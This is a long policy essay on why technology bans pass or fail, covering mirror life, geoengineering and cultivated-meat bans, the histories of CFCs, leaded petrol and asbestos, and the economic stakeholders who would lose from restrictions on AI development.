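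The synthetic biologists interested in mirror bacteria had less to give up than the virologists did. Nobody knows how to make a mirror bacterium, and some scientists think it is more than ten years away, so a moratorium stopped no nearly finished experiments and left no laboratory without work. The main practical use would have been mass-producing mirror-image drug molecules. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how synthetic biologists lost enthusiasm for the project as they discussed it with colleagues in other fields. The researchers with the most to lose from a ban were also among the first to understand the hazard.

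The group then organised support through a new body, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, arranging meetings on the risks and asking the American National Academies to hold a workshop on the science and possible governance. The National Academies published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In March 2026 the scientific advisory board of the United Nations warned that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several mirror components, including enzymes (BBC Science Focus). The American policy of July 2026 barred federal money for creating mirror organisms that could cause serious harm.

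Congress has not banned privately funded work on creating mirror life. There is little opposition to a ban, but the hazard is remote and nobody is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, so politicians have little to gain from acting soon. Kennedy made much the same case for delay in 1998. A national law would also solve only part of the problem. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that a mirror organism made by anyone could cause a global catastrophe, and that lasting prevention depends on working with rival scientific powers, above all China.

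The risk still gets attention. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 31, 2026) offers advice on how to explain it. But the consensus may weaken when somebody has to draft a rule. Mirror-image proteins that are not part of any organism seem to last longer in the body than natural ones and to provoke fewer immune reactions, which could make them useful as drugs. A ban on mirror bacteria alone would not affect this work, but a ban on every step that might lead to them could affect it a great deal. Drug researchers would then have a reason to object, as patient groups did in the cloning dispute. The disagreement would probably start over how to govern the milestones on the way to a mirror bacterium, which the National Academies' workshop discussed.

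### State bans on solar geoengineering

In April 2024, Tennessee became the first state to ban solar geoengineering. The law forbids releasing substances into the air within the state "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight", according to the website SRM360 (2025). In the best-known version of solar geoengineering, aircraft would spread fine particles high in the atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight. Nobody was doing this over Tennessee, but State Affairs' *Clear skies ahead?* reports that some of the bill's sponsors privately said their real target was "chemtrails".

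Believers in chemtrails think that the white lines behind aircraft are chemicals the government sprays on the public. The lines are mostly ice, which forms when water vapour in the exhaust freezes. Airlines don't leave them for the "express purpose" of changing the weather, so the law does not cover the trails that worried its supporters.

Florida and Louisiana passed bans covering solar geoengineering in 2025. Florida's bill made violations a felony, with fines of up to $100,000, according to The Daily Climate. The opposition came from a few researchers and from people who use cloud seeding, an older technique in which aircraft or ground stations release particles into clouds to produce rain or snow. No large company sold solar geoengineering or depended on it.

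Yet most of the bills failed, even though they had almost no organised opponents. Since 2023, legislators in 38 states have introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both, according to the University of Houston Law Center (2026), and only those three states, about 8 per cent of the 38, have enacted bans. Twenty-nine states had proposals in 2026. Many bills may have failed simply because few legislators cared about them.

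The wording may also have mattered. Utah, Idaho and several other western states use cloud seeding to increase their water supplies, so a ban on "weather modification" would end programmes that benefit farmers and water agencies there. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana had no comparable programmes. This is what we would expect if broadly worded bans attract more opponents. But all three are southern states with Republican legislatures, so a fair test would compare bills that exempted cloud seeding with bills that didn't, within similar states.

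Whether the bans are harmful depends on what one thinks of the technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* argues that they remove an option that might save many lives if cutting emissions proves too slow. There are also serious arguments for the bans, since reflecting sunlight could shift rainfall, and the planet would warm very fast if a large programme stopped suddenly. Some scientists want an international agreement never to use the technology. A ban can be defensible even if lawmakers passed it for a bad reason, but lawmakers who are mistaken about the hazard are unlikely to have weighed the harm a ban might do. The University of Houston Law Center recommends permits instead, which would stop unauthorised releases and let supervised research continue.

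State bans are also badly suited to either purpose. Particles released in the stratosphere spread around the world, so Tennessee's law cannot protect its residents from a programme based elsewhere, and researchers can run their experiments in another state. The bans' direct effect so far is probably small, but they might have a larger effect by discouraging universities and funders from starting work that more states could outlaw.

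### Ranchers, cultivated meat, and "bootleggers and Baptists"

Unlike the geoengineering bans, bans on cultivated meat stood to benefit an industry. Makers grow animal cells in tanks and sell the result as chicken, beef or fish. Florida and Alabama banned its sale in 2024, and the leaders of both states' cattlemen's associations stood beside the governors as they signed the laws, according to Fortune (2024). Texas became the seventh state with a ban in June 2025.

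Hardly anyone in Texas sold cultivated meat. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), one sushi restaurant in Austin began serving cultivated salmon in July, two months before the state's ban took effect. The president of the state's main cattle raisers' association called its position "preemptive".

The economist Bruce Yandle named such alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he ran the staff of the Federal Trade Commission. Southern Baptists wanted bars and liquor stores to close on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same law because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Yandle argued that regulation does best when one group supplies a public reason and another has money at stake. Industries and workers, he wrote, want protection "from competition, from technological change, and from losses", and a well-designed rule can provide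 it while appearing to serve only the public. The two groups don't need to cooperate. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, adds that without the Baptists, the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to pass the law.

In Texas, the cattle raisers supplied both the public justification and the commercial interest. They praised the legislature for protecting "our consumers, the beef industry and animal agriculture", according to Quality Assurance Magazine. People outside the industry can support protecting consumers, while the beef industry benefits from having one fewer competitor.

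But many ranchers did not want protection from cultivated meat. Nebraska's governor, Jim Pillen, one of the country's largest pork producers, pushed for a ban against opposition from ranchers and farm groups who said they could compete without the government's help (Fortune (2025)), and the ban passed. The National Cattlemen's Beef Association opposed outright bans, and so did the Meat Institute, which represents the big meat companies. One of its members, JBS, was developing cultivated meat of its own.

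The beef association wanted labelling rules instead. Its former president Mark Eisele said a ban would probably lose in court and labels would hold up better, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Why Wyoming Isn’t Joining The Ban On Lab-Grown Meat* (2025). In 2026 the association endorsed a federal labelling bill. Ranchers may also dislike the precedent a ban would set, since animal-welfare campaigners would like to ban some ranching practices. A label that makes the product sound unappetising could give the industry much of the benefit of a ban with less risk, which is the kind of trade Stigler's theory predicts.

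Bootleggers therefore help a ban but aren't essential. Abortion opponents led the campaign against research cloning, joined by some feminists and environmentalists, and none of them sold a competing treatment. Neither chemtrail believers nor the biologists who warned about mirror life had a product to protect. Even in Nebraska, a determined governor seems to have mattered more than the industry he said he was protecting.

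Yandle's theory explains who benefits from a law better than it predicts which laws will pass. Almost any rule gives somebody an advantage, so anyone who looks for a bootlegger after a rule passes will usually find one. The useful evidence is whether that group lobbied for the rule beforehand. By that standard, the cultivated meat bans in Texas, Florida and Alabama fit the theory, and the other three cases do not.

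### Why established industries block new technology

Yandle's point about technological change also applies to much older cases. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr describes Hans Spaichl, a coppersmith in sixteenth-century Nuremberg who invented a better lathe. The city council first rewarded him. Then, apparently under pressure from a guild of metal turners, it made him promise not to sell the lathe outside his own craft, and eventually it threatened to imprison anyone who sold one. Mokyr argues that in general, people whose skills or equipment suit the old method will probably lose in the market, so they turn to politics. He thought that competition between Europe's many states limited the damage, because an inventor driven out of one city could move to another.

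This limit also applies to the state bans. A company that can't sell cultivated salmon in Texas can still sell it in California. A national ban would hurt the company more, and an international one could end the business.

In "Monopoly Rights: A Barrier to Riches" (1999), Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott tried to estimate how much such blocking might cost. They modelled an economy in which the workers in each industry control who may supply labour for the existing method, and can make it expensive for anyone to start using a better one. Firms in the model keep using the inferior method, and use it inefficiently. Parente and Prescott found that removing these arrangements could roughly triple a country's output with the same resources. Because the model assumes such a group in every industry, the result is little guide to the cost of any one ban, but it suggests that many small acts of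 protection could together cause a very large loss of output.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in "Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development" (2000) that groups who lose money from a new technology usually cannot stop it unless they also have political power. Groups whose power is secure have less reason to stop it, because they can take a share of the economic growth. Powerful groups are more likely to block it if they expect to lose their power as a result. Acemoglu and Robinson later gave the example of the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary, who held back factories and railways in the nineteenth century because they feared the social changes that industry would bring.

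Parente and Prescott's account fits the Texas cattle raisers better, since they feared for their markets rather than their political power. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument may help explain why some ranchers were not worried. Cattle producers have a lot of influence in Nebraska and Wyoming, and if cultivated meat ever threatens their income, they can ask for help then. Neither account explains the geoengineering bans, which protected no established business.

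### Who speaks for future users?

Companies that sell a new technology have a reason to defend it, but they usually have much less at stake than everyone else combined. In a 2004 study of American profits since 1948, William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products. But consumers who have never seen a product don't know what they would lose if it were banned.

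Suppose a new kind of cultivated meat has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, it will be worth $1 billion a year to consumers and $20 million a year to its maker, while 10,000 ranchers will lose $10,000 a year each, or $100 million in total. The expected annual stakes are therefore $100 million for consumers, $2 million for the maker and $10 million for the ranchers. A ban would leave the country about $92 million a year worse off. But if only the maker and the ranchers are organised, the side favouring the ban has five times as much at stake as the side opposing it.

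The imbalance could just as easily help a useful ban pass. If the product were going to make people ill, the future patients would be no better organised than the future customers. We can therefore infer almost nothing about a ban's merits from how easily it passes.

The cases support this only in part. Texas, Florida and Tennessee did ban technologies that had few users, with little evidence that the technologies were harmful. But nobody has shown that the bans have done the public much harm so far, because cultivated meat was barely on sale and solar geoengineering was not in use. Any losses would be products and knowledge that may never exist, so they are very hard to measure.

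Future users are sometimes organised too. Research cloning had not cured anyone in 2002, yet the people who hoped to benefit from it defeated a bill to ban it that the president, the Catholic Church and a large majority of the House supported. They were able to organise because the diseases already affected them. A parent whose child has diabetes knows who would gain from a cure, and the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation had existed for decades. Someone who might die in a heatwave in 2060 has no such organisation to join. A new technology is therefore easier to defend if it promises to solve a problem that people already know they have.

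The patient groups turned out to be too optimistic. In 2005 the field's most celebrated success, by the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk, proved to be a fraud. Soon afterwards, researchers in Japan turned ordinary body cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, which removed much of the need for cloned embryos. A total ban would probably have harmed patients less than they feared, although no senator could have known that in 2002.

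Other groups have tried to speak for users who do not exist yet. The Good Food Institute, for example, campaigns for cultivated and plant-based products. *Free trade over fear* (FoodNavigator-USA, 2025) quotes an opponent of Nebraska's ban who argued that the new proteins would create markets for the state's corn and soybean farmers. This was a sensible argument, because those farmers already vote in Nebraska and have their own associations, but the legislature passed the ban. Companies have since challenged the bans in Florida and Texas in court, where they need to persuade a judge instead of a majority of legislators.

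The Texas ban on lab-grown meat lasts two years, so lawmakers will have to decide by September 2027 whether to renew it. Few Texans will have eaten lab-grown meat by then, and, as with fracking in New York, no business in the state will depend on it.

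## What happened to bans on technologies that many industries relied on?

Texas banned cultivated meat before any business there depended on it, but the United States eventually banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), leaded petrol and asbestos for most purposes even though they were widely used. When governments moved against them, CFCs cooled most of the world's refrigerators, nearly all cars ran on leaded petrol, and manufacturers put asbestos in products ranging from brake pads to floor tiles.

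### Why a product with many users may have few defenders

Suppose one company earns $20 million a year from making a chemical. Ten thousand factories buy it, and a ban would make each one spend an extra $5,000 a year on a substitute. The factories would lose $50 million a year in total, more than twice the supplier's loss. But if a campaign against the ban costs $10 million, the supplier has reason to pay for it alone and no factory does. Like the citizens in Olson's theory, most of the factories will free-ride.

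Wide use is a bigger obstacle to a ban when a few of the users are very large. If one of the factories belonged to a car maker that stood to lose $15 million a year, that company would also have reason to pay for the campaign against the ban. Users that already have a trade association can join the campaign at little expense. Users without a substitute will oppose the ban most strongly, because they may lose their whole business instead of $5,000.

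A supplier can also organise its customers, much as a policy entrepreneur organises the public. The supplier pays for staff and meetings, and the customers contribute their names and local influence. The coalition can draw support from more politicians than a supplier with one plant could, because its members may have workers in a hundred districts.

Users also resist a ban because of equipment they have already paid for. If a firm bought a cooling system last year that runs only on the banned chemical and should last 20 years, an immediate ban would destroy most of the system's value, but a ban that started in 20 years would cost the firm almost nothing.

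This dependence builds up over time, and the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem this creates in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available.

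The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had made a similar argument about leaded petrol in the 1920s. According to Type Investigations (2000), he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that the fuel would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. By then, many cars would be unable to run on anything else. Henderson was right, but his warning also points to a weakness in Collingridge's account, because he identified the danger early, when the fuel was still easy to give up. He lacked proof, and the companies that paid for most of the research had little reason to look for it.

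### CFCs

A General Motors laboratory developed CFCs in the 1920s as refrigerants that were neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners and spray cans, to make foam, and to clean electronic parts. By the mid-1970s the chemical company DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

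In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years, and warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans.

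Spray cans were the first use of CFCs to be phased out. Consumers started avoiding CFC sprays, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced it would stop using CFCs. The federal government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, only four years after Molina and Rowland's paper. Manufacturers could switch to pump sprays or other gases, which were often cheaper.

CFCs had no such easy replacement in refrigeration and electronics. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont and other producers joined with industries that used CFCs in the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. They soon had little to fight, because the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss from about 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the public lost interest. DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its scientists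 had found several, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete while CFCs remained legal, so the lack of a ban was one reason there was no substitute.

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted it, and scientists did not yet agree on its cause, but it alarmed people in a way that a gradual decline had not. The following year DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would damage the ozone layer, and in September 1986 the company announced its support for an international limit.

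DuPont also had commercial reasons to support an international rule. Its managers expected a strict American law if they did nothing. European producers had kept selling CFCs for sprays after the aerosol ban, and an international rule would bind them too. By then CFCs earned little profit, and DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and few companies to be able to make them.

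Customers could bear that increase because refrigerant was a small part of the cost of the products they sold. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFCs, a substitute costing ten times as much would add $9 to the price, less than 2 per cent. Users worried more about the billions of dollars of equipment they already owned, so they cared a lot about the timetable.

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, froze consumption of the main CFCs and required industrial countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s. In March 1988, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making the chemicals altogether. Its replacements were not yet ready. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that alternatives for key uses, chiefly refrigeration, were at least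 five years away.

People still disagree about DuPont's motives. A company official told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe think the commercial decision came in 1986, so there was little left to discuss. According to *Du Pont*, a critical case study from Greenpeace, Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme, said the industry supported the treaty because its patents on CFCs had run out. DuPont officials denied that patents had influenced them. Profit cannot be the whole explanation, since the company had dropped its CFC substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely. It came to prefer a worldwide ban only after it expected some kind of ban anyway.

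The treaty grew stricter in stages. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Governments could ask for "essential-use" exemptions, but only where health, safety or the functioning of society required a CFC and no feasible alternative existed. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, and American patients could buy the most common type of CFC inhaler until the end of 2008. The exemption allowed a small amount of pollution to continue, but it kept asthma patients, who would have been very sympathetic opponents, from opposing the ban.

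Developing countries objected that industrial countries used more than 80 per cent of all CFCs and had caused most of the damage. Governments meeting in London therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of converting factories in developing countries. This promise of compensation was easier to trust than the kind Fernandez and Rodrik doubted, because developing countries could slow their phase-outs if the money stopped.

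DuPont did less well from the change than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their products to need no cleaning, so DuPont lost its most profitable remaining market. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and set limits on HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less. An environmental manager at one electronics firm said the industry had switched because the ban was coming "sooner or later". Once users believed a ban was coming, they had more reason to look for a replacement than to lobby.

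### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Drivers could buy leaded petrol by 1923. The next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive, and DuPont made most of it. General Motors held the patent, so it earned money on almost every gallon of leaded petrol sold.

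In the autumn of 1924, five workers died after making tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Some had fits of violent insanity before they died. Within days, New York City, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh and the state of New Jersey banned leaded petrol. It still had few users, and Collingridge thought technologies were easiest to control at that stage.

The bans on leaded gasoline did not last. Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925 while the Public Health Service held a conference, at which a Standard Oil executive called the additive, tetraethyl lead, "a gift of God". A committee of experts then studied workers and drivers for a few months and found no good grounds for prohibition, though it called for further research. Sales resumed in 1926. The companies insisted that the additive had no substitute, even though General Motors had studied alcohol fuels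 and iron compounds for the same purpose. Kovarik notes in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* that Henderson and other critics said alternatives existed but gave no specifics.

For the next four decades, the lead industry paid for most of the research on lead and health, and its scientists explained the results to the government. Bridbord and Hanson, two former EPA officials, describe this system and their part in ending it in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009). By the early 1970s, American cars were releasing 200,000 tons of lead a year. Every driver and every child breathed some of it, so the hazard was spread across nearly the whole population.

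The industry split when car makers needed lead removed from petrol to meet new limits on other exhaust gases, rather than to prevent lead poisoning. The limits followed the Clean Air Act of 1970, and car makers planned to meet them with catalytic converters, which stop working when lead coats the catalyst. General Motors had helped introduce leaded petrol, but it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and no longer profited from the additive. Its president, Ed Cole, became a leading advocate of unleaded petrol and pressed the oil industry to produce it, according to EPOnline's *Converting the masses* (1999).

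The EPA required filling stations to offer unleaded petrol for new cars from the 1975 model year. In December 1973 it issued a separate health rule, designed to cut lead emissions by about 60 to 65 per cent by 1980. Oil and lead companies fought this rule much harder, since it affected the cars already on the road. According to Bridbord and Hanson, while Hanson was drafting the rule, a lobbyist for an additive maker offered him a job at a considerably higher salary. Ethyl first won in court in January 1975, but the full appeals court upheld the rule in March 1976. The industry had warned that the rule would endanger as many as 50 refineries, but only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule.

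Then the oil companies split over the lead limits. In 1981 the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits, which most refiners had wanted for years. But several large refiners had already invested in equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead, and relaxing the limits would remove their advantage over small refiners that had not. The large refiners decided it was in their interest to keep the rules and end the exemptions for small refineries, according to *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003). In October 1982 the administration tightened the programme instead of relaxing it.

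The new rules let refineries trade the right to add lead. For example, under a limit of one gram per gallon, a refinery that could easily get down to half a gram could sell the unused half-gram to another of equal size, which could then use a gram and a half. Total lead stayed the same, the seller made a profit, and the buyer got time to buy new equipment. The EPA lowered the actual limit from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.5 in 1985 and 0.1 in 1986. By then most refiners had accepted the policy, and only the additive makers and small refineries still opposed it. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

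Other countries took longer. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021). That year UNEP started a partnership of governments and companies to help them stop. Local oil dealers and lead producers resisted the effort. Innospec, the main remaining maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia so that those countries would keep buying it. Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021. Many small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel, because their engines need very high-octane fuel and regulators must approve any replacement.

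### Asbestos in the United States

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist heat and chemicals. American industry used it in insulation, roofing, cement pipes, brakes and thousands of other products. Doctors knew by the 1930s that it scarred the lungs, and by the mid-1960s they had strong evidence that it caused lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. These diseases usually appear decades after exposure.

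Lawsuits reduced the use of asbestos in the United States long before any general ban. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled for an insulation worker named Clarence Borel, which opened the way for many more claims, and in 1982 the largest American asbestos company filed for bankruptcy. The lawsuits gave manufacturers good reason to leave asbestos out of new products. American consumption fell from roughly 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than a tenth of that by 1989.

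In 1989, the EPA issued a rule to ban nearly all remaining asbestos products in three stages by 1997. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. At the time, the Toxic Substances Control Act required the agency to choose the least burdensome way to make a chemical reasonably safe, and the judges held that the EPA had not properly considered anything short of a ban.

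The court also objected to the costs. The agency estimated that the whole rule would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method of counting, or about $2 million to $5 million a life. The court criticised the EPA for defending one part of that spending, $23.7 million to save less than a third of a life, which is more than $70 million a life. It also faulted the agency for neglecting the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes that might work less well. After the decision, only bans on new uses and on a few minor products remained.

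The manufacturers had enough at stake to pay for the lawsuit, but their power as a lobby only partly explains why they won. The case turned on the wording of a statute, and some of the court's questions about costs were reasonable. Despite the ruling, American companies continued to abandon asbestos because they feared lawsuits. The European Union banned it by 2005, with an exception for certain existing chemical plants.

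In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to judge a chemical's risk without considering costs. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. By then few users were left. The most important were eight plants that used asbestos diaphragms to make chlorine, which water companies need for disinfection. The rule gave most of these plants five years to stop using asbestos, and allowed up to 12 years for a company that had to convert three of them.

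Chemical industry associations then argued that the EPA's rule went too far, while a union and several public health groups thought it did not go far enough. In June 2025 the Trump administration said it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped the plan in July (Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025)). In May 2026 the industry coalition withdrew one of the three claims in its lawsuit because the companies were already complying with the requirement it challenged (Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026)).

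On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges without deciding whether the rule was lawful. Judge Kurt Engelhardt wrote that none of the groups had properly shown that the rule injured its members, which a party must do before a federal court can hear its case (Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). The industry associations' opening brief had barely discussed the point. The ban therefore stands and is the first asbestos ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act to survive an appeal, according to Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*.

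The asbestos rule may have survived by luck. Two months earlier, a different panel of the same court, with one judge in common, had struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on the solvent methylene chloride because the agency had exceeded its authority under the same act. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* notes that the asbestos judges expressly declined to say what this meant for future cases. The asbestos rule also does not remove asbestos already in old buildings.

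### What best explains the outcomes?

The table compares the three bans in the United States. It gives two starting dates for each product because the choice of date matters a great deal.

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Producers** | A handful of chemical companies | One seller of the additive at first, and a few later | A few mining companies and many manufacturers |
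| **Main uses** | Refrigeration, sprays, foam, cleaning electronics | Nearly all cars | Insulation, building materials, brakes, chlorine production |
| **Early warning** | 1974: theory of ozone loss | 1924: deaths of workers | 1930s: lung disease among workers |
| **Stronger evidence** | 1985–88: ozone hole and its cause | Early 1970s: lead from traffic in children's blood | Mid-1960s: cancers among insulation workers |
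| **Substitutes** | Cheap for sprays, expensive for cooling | Other additives and better refining, at a higher cost | Good for most uses, slow and costly for chlorine plants |
| **Who in industry gained from a ban** | DuPont and other large producers | Car makers, and later large refiners | Makers of substitutes |
| **Main ban** | 1996, with exemptions | 1996, for road vehicles | 2024, with deadlines up to 12 years |
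| **Years from early warning / stronger evidence** | 22 / about 10 | 72 / about 25 | About 90 / about 60 |

The number of producers explains very little about how long each product lasted. All three products had a small group of companies with much to lose, as Olson's theory requires for a strong defence. Leaded petrol had the fewest producers at the start and lasted for more than 70 years after the first deaths, but CFCs also had few producers and disappeared much faster. Having few producers may even make it easier for an industry to stop opposing a ban. DuPont was so dominant in CFCs that its decision changed the whole industry's position, which hundreds of small manufacturers could not have done in a single announcement.

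Visible harm often explains when a government acted, but not whether the action lasted. The ozone hole restarted stalled negotiations, and the deaths in New Jersey led to bans within days, but those bans soon lapsed. Asbestos had by far the most visible victims of the three, yet its ban took the longest. Victims' lawsuits made a ban less urgent because they drove companies away from asbestos without one.

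The availability of substitutes best explains how these bans fared. The best evidence comes from comparing different uses of the same product, where the producers and the hazard are the same. The United States banned CFCs in most sprays within four years but took 22 years to ban them in refrigeration. Drivers stopped using leaded gasoline decades ago, but pilots of small aircraft still use it. Builders stopped using asbestos well before chlorine plants did. In each case, the use with the cheaper and simpler replacement ended first.

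But a substitute is not enough unless somebody influential wants people to use it. Alternatives to leaded petrol existed in the 1920s, when General Motors and Standard Oil made money from the lead additive. The alternatives succeeded in the 1970s, when General Motors needed unleaded petrol for its catalytic converters. Maxwell and Briscoe call an alliance between environmentalists and companies that stand to profit a coalition of "the green and the greedy", similar to Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists". Such a split in the industry may matter as much as the substitute, although a company is unlikely to support a ban unless it has something else to sell or use.

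Governments also helped to create the substitutes and the splits within industries. DuPont shelved its research on substitutes when regulation looked unlikely, and large refiners turned against deregulation only after earlier rules had made them invest. Supporters of a ban may therefore not need to wait for a substitute, because a believable threat of a ban, with a long enough deadline, can give companies a reason to develop one.

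Three cases cannot establish any of this firmly, especially as all three products ended up banned. Cigarettes and coal are also widely used and well known to be harmful, yet most countries still allow them, even though coal has substitutes for generating electricity. A fair test would compare a large sample of hazardous products, including those that governments never banned, and record what substitutes existed before each decision. That would be difficult, because the products that nobody seriously tried to ban would be the easiest to overlook.

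All three products were also single substances that did a particular job, so users could replace the substance and keep the refrigerator or car that used it.

### Has anyone banned a general-purpose technology?

None of the three products was fully a general-purpose technology, since none kept improving and prompting new inventions across the economy as electricity did. There seems to be no clear case of a country banning such a technology outright after its industries came to depend on it. Governments have abandoned many other technologies, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, but hardly any businesses relied on them.

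Printing in the Ottoman Empire may be the closest example, though historians dispute whether a general ban ever existed. Writers often say that the sultans banned printing from the late fifteenth century until 1727, when one of them authorised a press for books in Turkish. The empire's Jews and Christians printed books in their own scripts for most of that time. Even if there was a ban, it prevented an industry from growing rather than closing one that others depended on.

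Governments have often restricted particular uses of these technologies. In 1865 Parliament required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of any steam vehicle on British roads, and limited its speed to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. The law held back road vehicles until 1896, but it did not affect steam engines in factories, ships or railways, which had far more powerful owners. Railway and stagecoach companies also had an interest in keeping steam carriages off the roads.

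New York restricted steam trains even though they had a powerful defender. In January 1902 a steam train ran past signals in a smoky tunnel under Park Avenue and hit another train, killing 15 people. The state then banned steam locomotives from most of Manhattan, starting in 1908. The New York Central, one of the country's largest railway companies, had to electrify its lines. Electric trains were already practical, and the company could sell building rights above its tracks once the smoke was gone, which paid for part of the work. The railway kept its passengers, and steam trains kept running almost everywhere else.

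In 2023 the European Union adopted a rule that would in effect end the sale of new petrol and diesel cars in 2035. The rule did not cover ships, generators or cars already on the road, and electric cars were already selling well. But several large car makers had invested heavily in combustion engines and were losing sales to Chinese electric models. After lobbying from the industry and from governments of countries where it employs many people, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to require a 90 per cent cut in emissions from new cars instead of 100 per cent, which would let manufacturers keep selling some cars with combustion engines.

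## Who would pay for a restriction on AI development, and who has organised?

The European Union's car rule would have let drivers keep the cars they already owned. A restriction on AI could likewise let people keep the models they already use, or it could take those models away. How many people would have a reason to fight the restriction depends largely on which of these it does.

### Three restrictions and their losers

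A government could halt the training of models beyond today's frontier, ban the training of any new general model, or ban the use of existing models.

| | Halt beyond today's frontier | Ban on all new general models | Ban on using existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading developers** | Keep current sales, lose future growth | Also cannot replace ageing models | Lose nearly all their revenue |
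| **Smaller developers** | Lose little, and may catch up | Lose the chance to build anything new | Lose nearly all their revenue |
| **Chip makers and cloud firms** | Lose orders for the largest training runs | Lose most orders for training | Lose most of their AI business |
| **Investors** | Lose whatever value depends on growth | Lose somewhat more | Lose most of what they put into AI |
| **Business users and the public** | Lose improvements they have not seen | Also lose updates and specialised models | Lose tools they use every day |
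| **Governments** | Lose a possible lead, unless rivals also stop | Lose the same, and new military models | Lose tools already in service |

The leading developers have the most at stake relative to their size. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $65 billion. Axios, citing unnamed sources, later put OpenAI's at about $70 billion. A ban on using AI models would end almost all of this income. If only frontier development were halted, both companies could keep selling their existing models, but rivals could keep training until they caught up, and competition would then push prices down. Such a halt might therefore help the developers just behind the leaders, and could split the industry as catalytic converters split car makers from the makers of lead additives.

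Investors could lose a great deal even if no customer lost anything. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had sales of $96.2 billion in the three months to July 2026, according to Fortune. Its market value was about $6 trillion in October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). That is roughly 16 times a year's sales at that quarter's rate, a price investors pay because they expect sales to keep growing. If a halt to AI development cut Nvidia's market value by a quarter, shareholders would lose $1.5 trillion. Some of that loss would fall on people saving for a pension, who might never connect the loss with a vote in Congress.

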